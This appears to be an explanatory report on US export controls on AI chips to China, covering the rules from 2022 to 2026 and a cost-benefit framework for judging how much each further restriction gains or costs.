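# Setting the right level of AI chip export restriction: why it is unknown and how experts disagree

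## What the controls restrict and how the limits have moved since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has required a government licence to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The limit has changed every year since, and in 2025 the government dropped two restrictions within months of announcing them. No one has shown which limit is right, because the effect of each further restriction depends on quantities that no one measures well, including how much computing power it would deny China.

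### The chips and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that multiplies and adds them. Engineers train a model by running batches of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the parameters after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Training the largest models can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but a popular service answers a great many requests. Training and inference both require simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed for video games, do well.

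The usefulness of an AI chip depends on three speeds: how fast it calculates, reads from memory, and exchanges data with the chips around it. Training a large model depends most on calculation and the links between chips. Inference depends more on memory, because the chip has to read the parameters again for every word it produces. Ordinary memory is too slow for this, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. American regulators have based their limits on each of these speeds at different times.

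Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and AMD is its main rival among firms that sell them. Both are American, and neither manufactures its own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using HBM mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and machines from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. China's best-known designer is Huawei, which sells a line of AI chips called Ascend. Some experts think restricting HBM is the easiest way to limit Huawei's production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

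### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, destination, buyer and use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if American technology, software or equipment went into making it, according to *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq. This allows BIS to control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships to Malaysia.

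Chips that require an export licence can still be exported if officials approve the application, and that decision depends largely on the review policy, which tells officials how to treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh each application against stated conditions. The government can therefore loosen the controls a great deal by changing the review policy, without taking any chips off the list.

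The strictest controls apply to countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, all of which are under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes and adds Macau by name.

### Five settings

The restriction level, meaning how tight the controls are overall, depends on five things that BIS can change separately. It can cap the performance of a single chip. It can cap the number of chips, because a buyer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and wiring. It can restrict destinations based on ownership as well as geography, since a data centre in Malaysia may belong to a parent company in Beijing. It can regulate remote access, where a customer rents computing power in a data centre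 abroad without taking delivery of a chip. It can also restrict the machines, design software and memory that Chinese firms need to make their own chips.

Tightening one control shifts demand to other routes. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips as BIS tightened limits on sales to China, and data centres in those countries offered computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

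"Tighter" can mean a change to any of the five, and a single rule can tighten some and loosen others. In one January 2026 document, BIS opened a route to China for much stronger chips, capped their number, and kept the route closed to Chinese-owned data centres abroad. Today's controls are looser than those of 2023 on performance per chip but tighter on remote access, so arguments over whether Washington has "eased" or "toughened" its policy often go unresolved.

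### October 2022 and October 2023: designing below the line

The controls that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the work of Americans who support such activity anywhere in the world. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it both calculated above a certain speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

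The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and link speed. It covered Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the link speed to 400 GB/s and keeping the speed of AI calculation the same. Slower links delay training because chips that share a job have to wait for one another, but engineers can recover part of the lost speed in software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model.

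BIS closed the opening a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and replaced the link-speed test with two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. Limiting it is meant to stop manufacturers from selling the same computing power in smaller chips that each fall under the TPP limit. BIS also created a "grey zone" for chips that pass the tests but defeat their purpose. Sellers must notify the government before shipping these chips, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Because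 Chinese buyers had obtained chips through third countries, the rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 destinations and to any buyer with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country.

Within weeks Nvidia announced three more chips for China, of which the H20 was the most important. This time it cut the calculating power and kept the memory fast, since neither of the new tests measured memory. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank that opposed restricting the H20, called its specifications comparable to the H100's. That is fair for memory, of which the H20 has slightly more, but not for calculation, since the H20's TPP is about 2,400, roughly a seventh of the H100's. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them.

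When a threshold limits one specification, engineers will reduce that specification and keep the rest, and Nvidia's two rounds of redesign are the standard example. Chinese firms have done the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memory maker Changxin reportedly adjusted the features of its chips to fall under the October 2022 limits. These redesigns do not prove that the controls failed. Nvidia's H20 was a much worse training chip than the one Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, and that loss of performance is an effect of the controls, even if the officials who wrote them wanted a larger one.

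### December 2024 to August 2025: memory, the worldwide rule and the H20

In December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM, wider limits on chipmaking machines, and 140 additions to the Entity List (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). For some months afterward, a Chinese firm could not freely buy advanced HBM to put in its own chips but could still buy it inside an H20.

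Policy on tools has since both loosened and tightened. In 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software, then withdrew it in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. At the end of August it stopped letting a few foreign-owned chip factories in China receive American equipment without a licence. BIS said it would license what those factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees asked for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

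The most ambitious and shortest-lived change was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would have been exempt. Most of the world could have bought chips through approved data centres and within an allocation of total computing power. China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. In May 2025, amid protests from chip companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not formally repeal the text, and the leftover wording caused problems a year later.

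In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be sold in China without one. Sales stopped, and Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Chinese government then raised security objections to the H20. Some former officials criticised the deal because they thought it opened a national security decision to negotiation.

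### January 2026: the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, with 25% going to the US government. Nvidia had not weakened the H200 for export. The chip has the same computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. The rule that carried out the decision, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026.

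The new rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The 2023 tests had ignored memory bandwidth. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire puts the new ceiling at 13 times the processing power previously permitted. McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants a ban on all AI chip sales to China.

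The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau, and it comes with conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before the shipment leaves the country.

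BIS also capped the quantity of exports. For each model, the computing power that a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for domestic use since the model went on sale, so every further American sale raises the cap. McGuire estimated that the cap would allow about 1 million H200s, while the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated almost 900,000 (CNAS 2026).

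Critics doubt that the conditions will limit exports in practice. McGuire points out that HBM is scarce worldwide, so an exporter can hardly promise in good faith that selling chips to China won't reduce the supply for anyone else. Yet the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that such a promise was knowingly false. CNAS adds that the rule describes current policy more than it constrains anyone, since the administration can change it or approve exports above the threshold at any time. Officials can also refuse every application, so the rule alone does not show how many chips will be exported.

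The 25% payment explains why the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must go to the United States for testing before they go to China. The government collects the payment as an import tariff when they arrive. The 2018 Act forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether the arrangement would survive a court challenge. It may never face one, because the companies best placed to sue want the licences.

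### 2026: Chinese companies abroad and rented computing power

Until 2026, the rules were unclear about whether a Chinese company with a subsidiary in Malaysia could buy chips there or rent them from another company.

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for a Chinese company's subsidiary to buy advanced chips, wherever the subsidiary is. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its new worldwide system, and when BIS stopped enforcing the system, some in the industry thought the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS posted *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said the requirement still applied. Beijing criticised the step, though lawyers interviewed for Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms* (2026) saw it as more a clarification than a new curb. McGuire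 thought the gap had been real and large. In a post quoted in Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), he wrote that Chinese companies had "very likely" bought Nvidia's newest chips "at scale". Nvidia said that nothing changed for it, because a letter from the Commerce Department had already imposed the requirement on it directly. The legal requirement may well have stayed the same while practice changed, so it is hard to say whether the guidance tightened anything. BIS let data centres keep using chips they already had.

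BIS had long advised that a company that only rents out computing capacity is not exporting anything and so falls outside the rules. A bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law, as Gibson Dunn (2026) and later commentators note. Without that law, BIS released its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

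Under the rule, suppliers of advanced chips to a data centre in any country need a licence if they know that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. That is the total computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount in a small order without a licence.

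BIS wrote the rule to limit evasion. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large customer across several buildings. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers years after it received its chips needs permission, even if someone else imported them. If the operator of a foreign data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must presume they are ones the rule restricts. American-owned centres are not exempt. The only exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, and suppliers must report these to BIS.

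The same rule added a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates also has a licence requirement, with an exception for approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had given those buyers licence-free access in July, and within five months it tightened the limit for the other five countries. BIS also narrowed the ways chip factories can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, and it finally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

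The rule's legal basis is contested, especially BIS's interpretation of past obligations. BIS argues that the 2023 requirement, which covered exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, always applied when such a company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule, because BIS had backed the bill that would have granted that authority. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue doing so. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on key issues including the 12 million threshold and how BIS adds up computing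 power across linked sites.

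## Say what the restriction is for and what one more step gains and costs

Whether 12 million TPP is a sensible threshold for remote access depends on what Washington wants it to achieve. American officials and analysts have had at least four purposes for chip controls, so they could want different limits even if they agreed on the effects of a sale. Suppose everyone accepted that selling China another 100,000 H200s would raise its computing power by a known amount, that none of the chips would reach the Chinese military, and that Nvidia would earn a known sum. An official who wants the largest possible lead over China would refuse the sale. An official who only wants to keep American chips out of weapons programmes would allow it. Someone who wants to stay a fixed distance ahead would first ask how many chips American companies had bought that year. Someone who wants American firms to hold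 the Chinese market would want to sell more.

### Four purposes

For years the American government aimed for a relative lead, in which the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" and in 2022 rejected it in favour of "as large of a lead as possible". His speech appears in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*.

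McGuire defends the 2022 doctrine in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, a set of three short commentaries. In McGuire's view, China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so American policy can slow it down only through chips. Older chips matter too, because a buyer can link large numbers of weaker chips into a data centre good enough to train the most advanced models. If China had chips to spare, it could also build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

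An official who follows this doctrine knows which way to move the limit but not how far. The only reasons to stop are that BIS cannot enforce the next step or that the next step would backfire, leaving China stronger over time than it would otherwise have been. Whether backfire happens therefore matters most to the people most committed to tight limits.

If the goal is a relative lead, officials have a rule for when to stop tightening. Each time Nvidia brings out a new generation, they can allow exports of an older one and keep the distance constant. The January 2026 rule fits this pattern, whether or not officials intended it, since the H200 belongs to a chip family from 2022 and the newer Blackwell chips stay restricted. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* describes the result as access to good American chips "but not America's best". The difficulty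 is choosing how to measure the distance, because an official who counts only generations will miss a buyer who makes up for older chips by buying more of them.

The narrowest purpose is to keep American technology away from the Chinese military. In a 2007 rule, BIS said it would generally approve exports to civilian users in China and refuse those that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to Chinese military capabilities. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints the text and studies the rule's effects. This purpose can justify a loose limit or a very tight one, depending on whether exporters can tell civilian buyers from military ones. If they can, they can safely sell millions of chips to banks and online shops. Otherwise, any large sale may supply the military, and halving total sales would hardly affect the military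 because an army probably needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry does. Someone with this purpose should therefore care much more about how well exporters screen buyers than about the exact performance threshold.

ITIF wants American chipmakers to sell as much in China as they can, because sales take revenue from Chinese rivals and pay for research into the next generation of chips. Sales also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most AI developers use. Huawei's chips run on a different platform, CANN, and ITIF expects that developers who have done the work of switching may not want to switch back. On this view, even the 25% payment is a mistake, because it takes money from the companies whose research keeps the United States ahead.

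One piece of ITIF's evidence weakens its own argument. In September 2025, a month after Washington had approved H20 sales, Beijing told Chinese firms to stop buying Nvidia's products. ITIF concludes that the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted. But if Beijing will block purchases whenever its own chipmakers need customers, Washington cannot win the market by loosening the limit. Similarly, Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in the CFR collection that Beijing buys foreign chips to learn from them and intends to stop needing them.

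All four purposes rest on the assumption that Washington sets the limit alone. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, also describes arrangements in which the countries that supply a dangerous technology jointly decide what is safe to sell, and others in which everyone concerned agrees on conditions for trade. Under either, the right limit would depend partly on what other governments would accept.

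### How soon computing power becomes decisive

People who agree on a restriction's purpose can still disagree about which years matter most. A limit that slows China now but speeds up its chip industry later is worth having only if the next few years matter more than the years after them.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, published by the law and economics think tank ICLE early in the second Trump administration, compares two forecasts. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, denying China chips limits how much advanced AI it can use, even if Chinese companies develop or copy the models themselves. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mostly have cost Nvidia revenue and sped up that industry's growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for tight controls because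 he expected very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, distrusted chip controls because of the long forecast. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, noted that the heads of AI companies have their own incentives, added a few years to their forecasts and arrived at 2030 or slightly later, between ICLE's two cases.

Experts also disagree about what it means for very powerful AI to "arrive". Dylan Patel, who runs a chip research firm, points out that training a model achieves almost nothing by itself. The economic and military effects come from running it at scale, which takes a great deal of computing power, so the years after a breakthrough could matter as much as its date. The right limit would then depend on both when the first very powerful model appears and how long afterwards China would be short of chips.

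By early 2026 some analysts had concluded that the decisive moment was moving further away. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) takes its framework from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, or level off for a long time. If it accelerated, Sullivan and Feldman wanted controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". The Brookings paper argued that progress had hit a wall, and concluded that the case for the toughest controls had gone. AI models have improved a great deal since February 2026, so that conclusion can no longer rest on a plateau having already begun. Someone who expects a plateau to begin in 2027 could still argue that it would remove the case for the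 toughest controls.

Someone who believes that superintelligence is decades away can still want tight limits for the next few years. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the CFR collection, expects the contest for AI markets to be long but thinks military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, and AI will matter in any such crisis even if it has not surpassed humans.

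Thompson's solution was to choose the type of control according to the time horizon. He proposed dropping the limits on finished chips, which push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and tightening the limits on chipmaking machines, which hold those suppliers back.

### What one more chip changes

Officials at BIS usually choose whether to allow a little more or less than last year, and rarely whether to have controls at all. They therefore need to know the marginal effect, meaning what changes when the limit moves by one step.

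Take the smallest step, the sale of one more chip with the computing power of an H100. Analysts convert other chips to the same unit, the H100-equivalent. If the Chinese buyer would otherwise have gone without, China gains one H100-equivalent. If the buyer would have bought a Huawei chip with 60% of the power, China gains only 0.4. Displacement, or d, is the share of the sale that replaces computing power the buyer would otherwise have had from another source, whether a Chinese factory, a smuggler or a rented data centre in Malaysia. The immediate gain in China's computing power is

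1 − d

The value of d depends on Chinese production capacity as well as on the buyer. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a chip that one customer turns down goes to another, and d is close to zero. If Huawei has spare capacity, a lost order reduces its output. McGuire argues that Chinese production falls far short of demand, which implies a low d. ITIF argues that Chinese chipmakers expand to serve whatever part of the market Nvidia leaves, which implies a higher one. If American firms sell China a million H100-equivalents, China's net gain is 800,000 when d is 0.2 and 200,000 when d is 0.8. The H20 and H200 decisions are the closest thing to a test of which figure is nearer the truth.

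The sale has later effects as well. Chinese chipmakers lose an order, and with it some money, experience and software developers, so they may produce less computing power in future years; call that loss g. The American seller earns revenue, part of which pays for research; call its value to the United States r. Buyers in other countries may become more or less likely to stay with American chips; call the value of that f. Finally, let w₁ be the harm to the United States from each extra unit of Chinese computing power today and w₂ the harm from each unit later. Selling one more chip then benefits the United States if

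r + f + w₂g > w₁(1 − d)

Two of these quantities, g and f, may be negative. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's view that China buys chips to learn from them implies that a sale could raise later Chinese output, which would make g negative. McGuire's fear of Chinese data centres abroad implies that f is negative. But some evidence suggests that g is positive, since Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms spent more on research after the 2007 rule cut them off from American goods.

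Each of the four purposes implies different values for these symbols. McGuire sets w₁ high and gives r little weight. Someone who worries only about the military would set w₁ to the harm a chip does in military hands multiplied by the chance that it gets there. Someone who wants a relative lead would keep w₁ small while China is far behind and raise it steeply as the gap closes. ITIF gives the most weight to r, g and f. People who disagree about timing disagree about the ratio of w₁ to w₂. If the next three years decide everything, w₂ is close to zero, and the damage a sale today would do to China's future chip industry cannot justify it, however large that damage is.

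### Why the total effect does not settle the next step

Much of the evidence about controls concerns their total effect, meaning how far everything BIS has done since 2022 has set China back. DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both said that a lack of American chips constrains Chinese AI. Those statements are good evidence that the controls as a whole have had some effect, but poor evidence of what one more restriction would do.

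Suppose BIS had tightened the limit in five steps that removed 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 units of computing power. The average step would have removed 2 units, 20 times as much as the last one. Effects would shrink like this if the early steps removed chips with no substitute and the later ones removed chips that Huawei could nearly match. An analyst who used that average to justify a sixth step would badly overestimate its effect.

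The opposite error is also possible. Suppose Chinese companies could obtain chips through five routes, each with enough capacity for everything they wanted to buy. Their purchases would not fall until the fifth route was closed, and then they would stop. The 2026 rules on foreign subsidiaries and remote access may work this way.

Loosening a restriction does not undo the effects it has already had. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that Washington pushed China towards self-reliance by restricting chips, then taught it that the United States backs down under pressure by relaxing the limit. If the 2022 controls persuaded Beijing to fund a domestic chip industry, selling H200s in 2026 will not persuade it to stop. The damage that one more sale does to Chinese chipmakers, g, could then be much smaller than the boost they got from the original ban. Much of the case for loosening relies on evidence of that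 boost, when it should rely on an estimate of g.

### A five-year example

An invented example shows the role of time. The target country's own chip output doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 16 in the fifth. If foreign firms sell it 3 units a year, and these sales take customers from the domestic industry and delay its growth by one year, its own output becomes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the imports, it obtains 4, 4, 5, 7 and 11 units.

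| Year | New computing power without sales | New computing power with sales | Total so far without sales | Total so far with sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 32 | 19 | 63 | 50 |

With sales, the target is for four years ahead of where it would be without them, level after five and well behind after six. A government that cares about the first four years should refuse to sell, and one that cares about the tenth should sell, even if both have the same beliefs about chips.

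A researcher who studied only the first year would find that every imported unit added to the total, and would correctly report a displacement of zero. That result would mislead anyone interested in the sixth year, because the harm to the target appears only after the missing growth has compounded. Measurements of d taken soon after a policy change have the same weakness, and policy has changed so often since 2022 that researchers have seldom been able to measure over a longer period.

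If sales set the domestic industry back by half a year instead of a full one, the break-even date moves only modestly, to about six years. It matters more whether sales cause any delay at all and whether the domestic industry keeps growing. With no delay, sales add 15 units over five years, for a total of 46 against 31, and never help the seller stay ahead. They also never help if domestic output reaches 4 and stays there because the country cannot make enough fast memory. Sales still delay the industry by a year in that case, but after six years the target has 34 units with sales and 19 without. The argument that selling weakens a rival therefore requires the rival to be capable of fast growth. McGuire doubts that Huawei can scale up, while ITIF expects it to become a serious competitor, so they partly disagree about which of these cases China is in.

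Someone unsure of the horizon can weigh the outcomes by their probability. Suppose the decisive moment will come after either three years, when sales have given the target 6 extra units, or six years, when they have left it 13 short. Selling then leaves the target with less on average unless the chance of the early date is above 13 in 19, or about 68%. This assumes that every unit does equal harm whenever the target gets it, which few people in the debate believe. If an extra unit in year three does twice the harm of one in year six, that threshold drops to about 52%. Nobody can check these estimates of harm, and small changes in them are enough to reverse the recommendation.

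### Nobody has done the sum for real

No one has put real values into this calculation for chips, as several people have noted. In Marginal Revolution's *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that American policy had made it harder for China to use high-quality chips in AI but had also sped up the arrival of good AI systems that do not need the best chips. More than two years after the restrictions took effect, Cowen concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether that trade-off is favourable.

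*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has the most detailed data on the American side. It also found "no systematic evidence" on how export controls balance economic losses against gains in national security, and it cites a commentator who was surprised that nobody had done a comprehensive cost-benefit analysis. The report measures what controls cost the American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese firms, which is part of r, but it puts no value on the security gains. The effects on the restricted country have been studied even less. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of the field that calls them severely understudied.

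The missing evidence matters more because theory alone cannot establish that restriction always or never benefits the country imposing it. Crosignani and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which controls are worth imposing even though they destroy some value for domestic firms, and another in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise welfare in the country that imposes them. Both results depend on the values the theorists choose.

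### What the formal models leave out

Economists have recently begun to model trade in strategic goods, and their models are useful mainly for identifying which quantities matter. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, considers two countries, Sovereign and Adversary, that bargain over something both want, such as the political status of Taiwan. Both know that a breakdown in the talks would mean a costly conflict. A country's resilience is its welfare in conflict minus its welfare in peace, which is normally a negative number. The closer it is to zero, the less the country fears conflict and the less it will concede to avoid one. Sovereign's welfare after the bargain is

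W = V + bR − cR′ + a constant

where V is its ordinary peacetime welfare, R is its own resilience, R′ is Adversary's, and b and c stand for the bargaining strength of Adversary and Sovereign respectively. Sovereign gains by becoming more resilient itself or by making Adversary less so.

Kooi finds that Sovereign has a reason to trade more freely in peacetime, rather than ban exports, and to threaten to stop in a conflict, because the trade gives Adversary more to lose. Kooi gives the example of Russia selling Germany cheap gas, so that German companies invest in plants that are worth little without it.

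Chips fit this argument less well than gas because a chip keeps working after the seller stops selling. Say Adversary's welfare is 100 in peace and 80 in conflict, so its resilience is −20. If chip sales raise the peacetime figure to 105 and a cut-off removes all of that benefit, resilience falls to −25 and Sovereign gains 5c. But if the chips already delivered raise Adversary's welfare in conflict to 84, its resilience is −21 and Sovereign gains only c. If the chips are worth more in conflict than in peace, Sovereign loses by selling them. The leverage from a chip sale therefore depends on how soon China would need to replace the chips.

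Kooi acknowledges that the bargaining weights, b and c, are unknown, and so asks which American industries would benefit most from additional investment instead of how large a policy should be. The unknown weight multiplies the result for every industry equally, so it does not affect the ranking. Semiconductors come first in a scenario in which the United States loses its trade with Taiwan. A ranking of industries helps in deciding where to spend a subsidy, but it does not show where BIS should set a threshold.

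*Strategic (Dis)Integration* (2024), by John Sturm Becko and Daniel O'Connor, addresses a closely related problem. As both Kooi and Liu and colleagues describe it, a country chooses its peacetime trade and industrial policies for the leverage they will provide in a future conflict. Liu and colleagues object that such strategies have to allow for the target's innovation, because a restriction that prompts a rival to invent substitutes can leave the rival more resilient. This effect is g again, and the objection also applies to Kooi's model.

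In *Strategic Resilience*, Becko and O'Connor consider a small country that expects a larger partner to use trade as a weapon. If the two countries' wishes differ moderately, the small country should subsidise industries that would be useful if trade stopped. If they differ more, it should accept larger economic losses to make coercion fail. China is not a small country, but the same reasoning suggests that its spending on chips depends on how hostile it expects Washington to be, as well as on how many chips Washington lets it buy, so a single sale might change very little.

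Kooi assumes that bargaining always succeeds, so threats of conflict are never carried out. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, let the risk of escalation vary. They find that decoupling from China through higher tariffs may reduce the concessions the United States must make to keep the peace, but can also make escalation more likely, because each side has less to lose. ICLE raises the same worry about Taiwan. China would lose less from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories if it could not buy TSMC's chips, and less still if it had learned to make its own. The inequality above omits this risk, which could outweigh all the terms it includes.

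Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, come closest to a formula for the limit. They work out the best tax on exports of goods with both military and civilian uses, and illustrate it with American chips. They estimate that of each dollar of chip sales to China, roughly 20 cents' worth ends up with the Chinese military and roughly 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside imported electronics, which a tax would make more expensive for Americans. The case for a tax depends on how far the first amount, weighted by how much the United States cares about military advantage, exceeds the second. To set that weight, they infer from defence budgets that Washington values winning a possible conflict with China at 2.5 times annual American GDP, though the figure is sensitive to assumptions about the size of existing weapons stockpiles. A government that can only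 ban a good or leave it alone will ban it once the best tax is high enough.

The formula then divides by the elasticity, which measures how easily the buyer can switch suppliers. If the difference were 10 cents, an elasticity of 2 would give a tax of 5 cents on the dollar and an elasticity of 5 would give 2 cents, leaving aside the ordinary reasons for taxing trade. The easier it is for China to replace American chips with its own, the less there is to gain from restricting them. Alekseev and Lin's general measure of military use takes its elasticities from American import data, which don't measure how readily a Chinese AI company would move from Nvidia to Huawei.

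## Estimate how much computing power the limit takes away

How much computing power a chip limit takes from China depends on how much Chinese companies can still get. They have four sources: American chips they bought legally, chips designed in China, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in data centres abroad. Analysts can estimate the first two fairly well from company accounts, but for smuggling and renting they have little more than court cases and press reports.

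Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI computing power run from 5 to 49 times, mostly because analysts count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts large AI machines by location and puts 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5. Epoch AI, a research group, used customs records to follow the chips themselves. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at roughly 16 times. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, estimates 21 to 49 times, but only for chips made in 2026 and only if nobody sells or smuggles any to China.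 None of these ratios shows who uses the chips, since a Chinese company can train a model on an American firm's chips in Malaysia.

### Chips that Chinese companies own

The fullest count by source is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It estimates that Chinese buyers have legally acquired about 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is narrow because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and most of what Nvidia legally sold to China from late 2022 was models made for that market.

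Nearly half of the total is H20s. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, because the unit measures 8-bit calculations per second and leaves out the H20's fast memory. China's H20s are worth about 224,000 H100s by calculating speed but at least 1.5 million by memory speed. An official who worries about Chinese companies training new models should use the smaller number, and one who worries about how widely China can deploy AI should use something closer to the larger.

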